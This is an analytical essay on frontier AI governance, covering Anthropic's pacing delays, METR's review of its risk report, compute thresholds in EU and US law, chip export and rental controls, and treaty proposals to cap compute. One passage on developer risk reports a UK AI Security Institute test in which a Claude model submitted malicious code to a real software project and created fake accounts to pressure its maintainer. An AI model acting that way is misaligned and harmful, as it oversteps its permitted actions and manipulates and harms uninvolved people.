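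Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, which makes them easy to abandon.

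The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effects of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because only one training run has to wait, and Anthropic can still use its researchers, chips and existing models for everything else.

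The waiting period sounds smaller but would have a much larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the model predicts. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
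| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The two analyses agree partly because they share a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, but Gould and Bostock give a simple reason for the modest effects. A developer that can't yet use its newest model for research uses the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

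A delay could be useless for safety and still be convincing evidence of Anthropic's intentions, if it cost the company a lot of money. The stock market is little help in judging the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing for its stock market listing on October 26. Investors had therefore known about most of the delay for five weeks.

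That filing is also the best evidence that the delay is real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. But a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The 14-day rule isn't backed by a similar legal risk. It exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

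Some people doubt Anthropic's motives altogether. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that its leaders were sincere. Amodei's proposed law somewhat supports that view, because it would apply only to frontier companies, and a company trying to protect itself from small competitors would want to burden them too.

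### What Anthropic told the public, and what it told METR

Outsiders can also compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an unusual chance to do this in 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

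The public statement was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but most readers would have imagined something lower. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference of 0.03 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 around METR's own later estimate. Anthropic's more serious omission was the uncertainty, which it described in private but not in public.

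Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold, and said it based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

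The public knows about the discrepancy only because Anthropic gave METR access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. A company determined to mislead people would probably not have let them in. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His explanation is plausible, though a company with something to hide could give the same one.

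Access on these terms depends on the company's goodwill. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the risk report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). It redacted nothing, but readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company has vetoed others.

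Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the companies are falling short of these commitments because they still want to protect their intellectual property.

### Sincere developers with dangerous chips

A developer may not control what happens to its chips, even if its stated intentions are sincere. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the data center's chips passed from a developer with a D in the AI Safety Index to one with a C+, and they could pass back when the contract ends. A government could also requisition chips in an emergency, regardless of what their owner had promised its customers.

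A developer's intentions may also change when its managers and owners do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the new shareholders may care less about safety than the founders do. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect its mission. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

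A developer's stated intentions do not constrain a thief who copies its model's weights. Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, which suggests effort but also shows how many problems there were. A model may also act against its developer's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

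Developers also make mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters that it had previously failed to notice, though it presumably intended the filter to work throughout.

Misjudging how hard the problem is would be a larger mistake. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Anthropic could keep every promise it has made and still build something catastrophic.

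### Why conduct should still count

Amodei's main argument for taking developers' choices seriously is that the risk from AI is not fixed. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack, for example, depends partly on its safeguards and how the developer tested them. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data shows that such choices can make a measurable difference with almost the same compute. A measure that leaves out these choices will be wrong about some developers, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

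Ignoring developers' stated intentions removes a reward for good conduct. If regulators and rival governments looked only at chips, a developer that used a tenth of its compute for safety testing would seem as threatening as one that used none. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this encourages its competitors to race.

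If developers got credit for documents alone, they would mainly produce more documents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. Safeguards that outsiders have tested and access that a company can't easily withdraw both deserve more credit than a framework.

Any credit would also need frequent review, because compute grows quickly. Suppose an analyst halves the threat assigned to each of a developer's chips because evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards work. If the developer's compute quadruples every year, its total assigned threat will return to the original level in six months.

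## How rules combine compute limits with judgments of intent

Governments already use measures of compute in their laws, but their rules differ in how much they also depend on who the developer or buyer is. The EU's AI law treats all developers alike once the compute used to train their models passes a threshold. American export controls use equally precise measures for chips, but whether a company can buy them depends mostly on where its parent company is headquartered. Some proposed treaties would cap everyone's compute, regardless of its intended use.

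### Laws based on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm across the EU) if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

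The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, only one of those criteria relates to compute. The others include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, test results, and how many people and businesses use the model, and none of the criteria concerns the developer's intentions. The EU postponed many of the Act's other duties in July 2026, but those for the largest models still apply, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

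President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP, and computing clusters able to do more than 10^20 operations a second. The threshold for biological models was lower because specialized models can be dangerous with much less compute. Training Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 20 times as much compute as that threshold, but the model came out a month after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

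Three states have since passed laws of their own:

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Main duties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
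| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only state that requires yearly audits.

The revenue test spares universities and small companies. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, instead used a training cost threshold of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but the governor vetoed it. Revenue does not indicate danger, however, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the heaviest duties.

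California's law makes some use of stated intentions. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, and the company can amend its framework if it publishes its reasons.

### One model against the lines

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

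- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^25 = 0.33

V3's main training run used a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, and about 3% of California's threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The two models therefore fall on opposite sides of that threshold despite having roughly equal ability. The Commission could still designate V3 under its other criteria, but California's law has no such alternative.

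The total also depends on what one counts. The AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. They wrote in 2024, before reasoning models. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, so excluding that compute could keep a very capable model below a threshold it should exceed.

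### Is compute good enough for a first filter?

Heim and Koessler favor these thresholds partly because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The calculation costs little, and a cloud company could check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler argue that once a model crosses the threshold, tests of what it can do should determine which safeguards it needs.

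*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Ideally, regulators would limit the risk itself, as they do in aviation, where American rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents a safe landing. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that well, so the paper recommends basing these decisions mainly on the model's capabilities for now.

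In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks thresholds will probably fail even as filters. Hooker points out that neither the EU nor the US government had justified its threshold or specified how to count FLOP, which left room for manipulation. Smaller models also often outperform larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B despite having 22 times as many parameters.

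The gap between the two models in that example is smaller when measured in FLOP. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers trained their larger model on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Both models were also trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes win, but argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

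Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a filter, which is to select models for testing. This reply works for harmless models above the compute limit, since testing can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test. Hooker's examples should make regulators worry about these missed models. The reply is therefore convincing for new dangers at the frontier but much weaker for dangers that have been around for a year or two, which smaller models can reproduce.

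Hooker would replace fixed compute thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An adjusting threshold solves the problem of more and more models exceeding a fixed one. But a threshold that covered the top 5% of 200 models would cover ten, whether two or fifty of the 200 were dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether their model would exceed it, and knowing this in advance is one of the main advantages of using compute.

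### How export controls measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does about half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed in a different format. TPP is essentially H100e in another unit and has the same weakness of leaving out memory.

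Chipmakers have repeatedly designed products to fall just under the limits. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS also created a "gray zone" of chips that fall below the threshold but that sellers must still report before exporting. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a threshold of 2,400, and the government later had to block it separately.

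### Judging buyers by country and parent company

BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can face controls because the United States considers it hostile or because it considers it careless about where chips end up. Group D:5, whose members are under an American arms embargo, includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2023 rules also covered 24 countries in groups D:1 and D:4 because BIS feared that chips sent there would be diverted to others, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023).

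The location of the buyer's parent company matters more than the chips' destination. According to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country has needed a license since November 2023, even if the chips are going to Singapore. Other rules restrict named companies or particular uses. BIS doesn't have to determine each Chinese company's intent, because the rules are based on the assumption that any of them could help the Chinese state.

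The most elaborate attempt to combine compute limits with judgments about countries was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close partners had no cap, while China and other embargoed countries faced an effective ban. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import 790 million TPP each from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The United States could double the cap for a country that adopted similar chip controls.

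The tiers worked much like the intent weights in Singer's formula, with one weight for allies, one for adversaries and one for everyone else. The cap did not depend on a country's size, so India got the same allowance as Luxembourg. It was also small, since 50,000 H100s do about 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision, the threshold at which Biden's 2023 order required the owner of a single cluster to report it.

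For most countries, the number of chips they could have depended less on the cap than on whether the US government trusted the company running them. A vetted company from a middle-tier country could eventually install the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country, more than six times the country's ordinary allowance. An American cloud company with the right status could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country, but had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. For Google, with roughly 5 million H100e, 7% would be 350,000.

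Goujon and colleagues thought that some of the caps and ratios were inconsistent with market logic and could soon be obsolete. They were never properly tested, because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally withdrew the framework in November 2026.

### What China may buy and rent

The United States still bars sales of Blackwell chips to China but now licenses some older ones. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, about a quarter of the number requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news report. Each is at least as fast as an H100, so together they would add more than 70% to the 1.2 million H100e that China had from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Few seem to have arrived. China at first blocked the imports, and in July the head of BIS said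 very few chips had been delivered.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes renting chips harder. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. That is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

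The rule combines a precise limit with several tests of who is using the chips and why:

- **Indirect users.** A data center's customer may be Brazilian, but if it trains models for a Chinese company, its compute can count toward the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this forces exporters to investigate their customers' customers.
- **Missing information.** If a data center can't or won't say who its customers are, the exporter has to assume the worst.
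- **Purpose.** Computing power used only to recommend products or posts doesn't need a license, as long as the exporter reports it.
- **Later changes.** Chips that are already in a data center can become subject to the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Exports of most advanced chips to five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) also need licenses. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt if the suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

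The exemption for recommendation systems is sensible, because they are the usual example of a harmless use of a lot of compute. But it is also hard to enforce. Meta has shown that a company can move chips from ranking posts to frontier AI within months, and the provision on later changes helps only if someone notices the move.

Oddly, a Chinese company can get a license to own far more chips than it can freely rent. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent alone. If the concern is what China could do in a confrontation, when it might lose its rented chips, 150,000 chips in Shenzhen should worry US officials more than 150,000 in Malaysia. The argument for restricting rentals is better if the aim is to slow the training of Chinese models now, since rented Blackwells are better than any chips China can legally buy.

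BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover cloud computing as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. Congress has not passed the bill.

### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls of its own on October 16, 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most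 AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

The American and Chinese approaches are nearly opposite. The United States restricts chips and, since November, remote use of them. The November rule also dropped the Diffusion Framework's controls on the weights of advanced closed models. China would restrict the models but not remote use. Each government seems to be protecting what it thinks rivals most want to copy or buy, so the rules are a better guide to commercial advantage than to which part of AI is most dangerous.

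The draft leaves officials a lot of discretion. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. If officials used the simplified licensing generously, little would change for companies like Moonshot that publish their weights. If they used it to hold back the strongest models, China would give up one of the few things it does that make exclusive control of AI harder.

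### Capping compute whatever the purpose

Belfield proposes a middle way between judging countries' intentions and treating all countries alike. An international agency would inspect each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Access would then depend on a test of a state's conduct rather than a guess about its intentions, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties help with nuclear power to inspections. Belfield notes that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies.

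Other proposals would simply cap compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, suggests banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. There is little agreement on the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four give numbers, and their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China:

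- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

The next table shows that the limits on chips and training fit together. It gives the time that various numbers of H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would need to reach each total.

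| H100s | Where the number comes from | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | MIRI's draft treaty | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | American rule on renting, November 2026 | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| 50,000 | Diffusion Framework's country cap | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need five years to reach the amount of compute at which MIRI's ban applies, so it would be acceptable for inspectors to miss a few small clusters. Under the American rental limit, training even a model the size of GPT-4 at one site would be very slow. The Diffusion Framework's cap would have allowed any country to exceed every model threshold now in force within two months if it put all its chips in one place.

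Scher and colleagues expect no trust between the parties. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and could demand surprise inspections. Inspectors would stay at the data centers to check whether chips were training new models or only running old ones. To enforce the ban on research, they would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. A country that cheated could face sanctions and, eventually, attempts to disrupt its project.

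The treaty uses compute to decide what may go ahead, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict at what scale AI becomes dangerous, so the limit has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of a model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Scher and colleagues' answer is consistent if one shares their view of the risk, but to anyone who doesn't, the treaty forbids many useful models, including any new ones as large as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP).

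The research ban exists because a compute cap alone wouldn't stay effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much in five years as 2.4 × 10^26 does today. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea and that a state could misuse the monitoring to oppress people, but they think superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a far greater danger to freedom.

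A harder objection to answer is that the treaty would leave existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could catch up quickly. SpaceX's Colossus 2, for example, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues rely on strong monitoring and the will to enforce the treaty, but two weeks gives governments very little time to agree on a response.

The treaty may also come too late. It would let people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would need more intrusive controls once AI could substantially automate AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic privately estimated that AI had nearly doubled the speed of its research. Controls on running models would be difficult even at monitored sites, and much harder for open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

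Such a treaty would still require judgments of intent, including whether a hidden cluster was a bureaucratic mistake or the start of a secret program, and whether a country that stayed out was dangerous or merely stubborn.

### Evasion, ageing and misjudgment

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* adds that a developer can distill a large model into one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though the EU's other criteria might cover the smaller model.

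The biggest gap is inference, which neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order covered. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this gap has limits, because a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. A threshold that included inference would have to depend on how each customer used the model, which a regulator can't know before release.

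Evading a compute limit usually means accepting lower performance. Nvidia had to sell China a much slower chip to stay under the limit, and a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. Rules about buyers can be evaded with almost no such sacrifice, because a front company needs little more than an address and some paperwork, and its chips run as fast as anyone else's. HeadTopics reports that the *New York Times* found largely empty offices at the addresses of two companies that a congressional committee chairman suspects of being fronts for smuggling. The rules that rely most on intent are therefore the easiest to get around by lying, and a government's TPP measurements are only as useful as its information about who owns the chips.

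Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as more models cross them and models below them become more capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold, up from about 30 in mid-2025, and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can at least change its threshold without a new law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding specific rules as regulators learn what works. This approach avoids writing a bad threshold into law, but it requires regulators with far more expertise than most governments have.

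Judgments about buyers go out of date too. Four of the companies that BIS approved to receive H200s and MI325Xs are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon added three of them after the approval. Two parts of the same government therefore reached different conclusions about the same buyers within months, although being on the list doesn't prove that a company would use the chips for military purposes.

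Country-based rules also restrict companies from friendly countries. Under the November rule, Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the easier of two kinds of approval because Israel isn't in the required country group, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without the other kind. A compute threshold avoids this problem by treating an Israeli designer, a Chinese lab and an American lab alike, but it puts the same burden on developers whom nobody has reason to fear.

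A wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong approval. BIS can grant the license a few months later, although by then the company may have found another supplier. But it can't recall chips from a buyer it wrongly trusted, and they will keep working for years.
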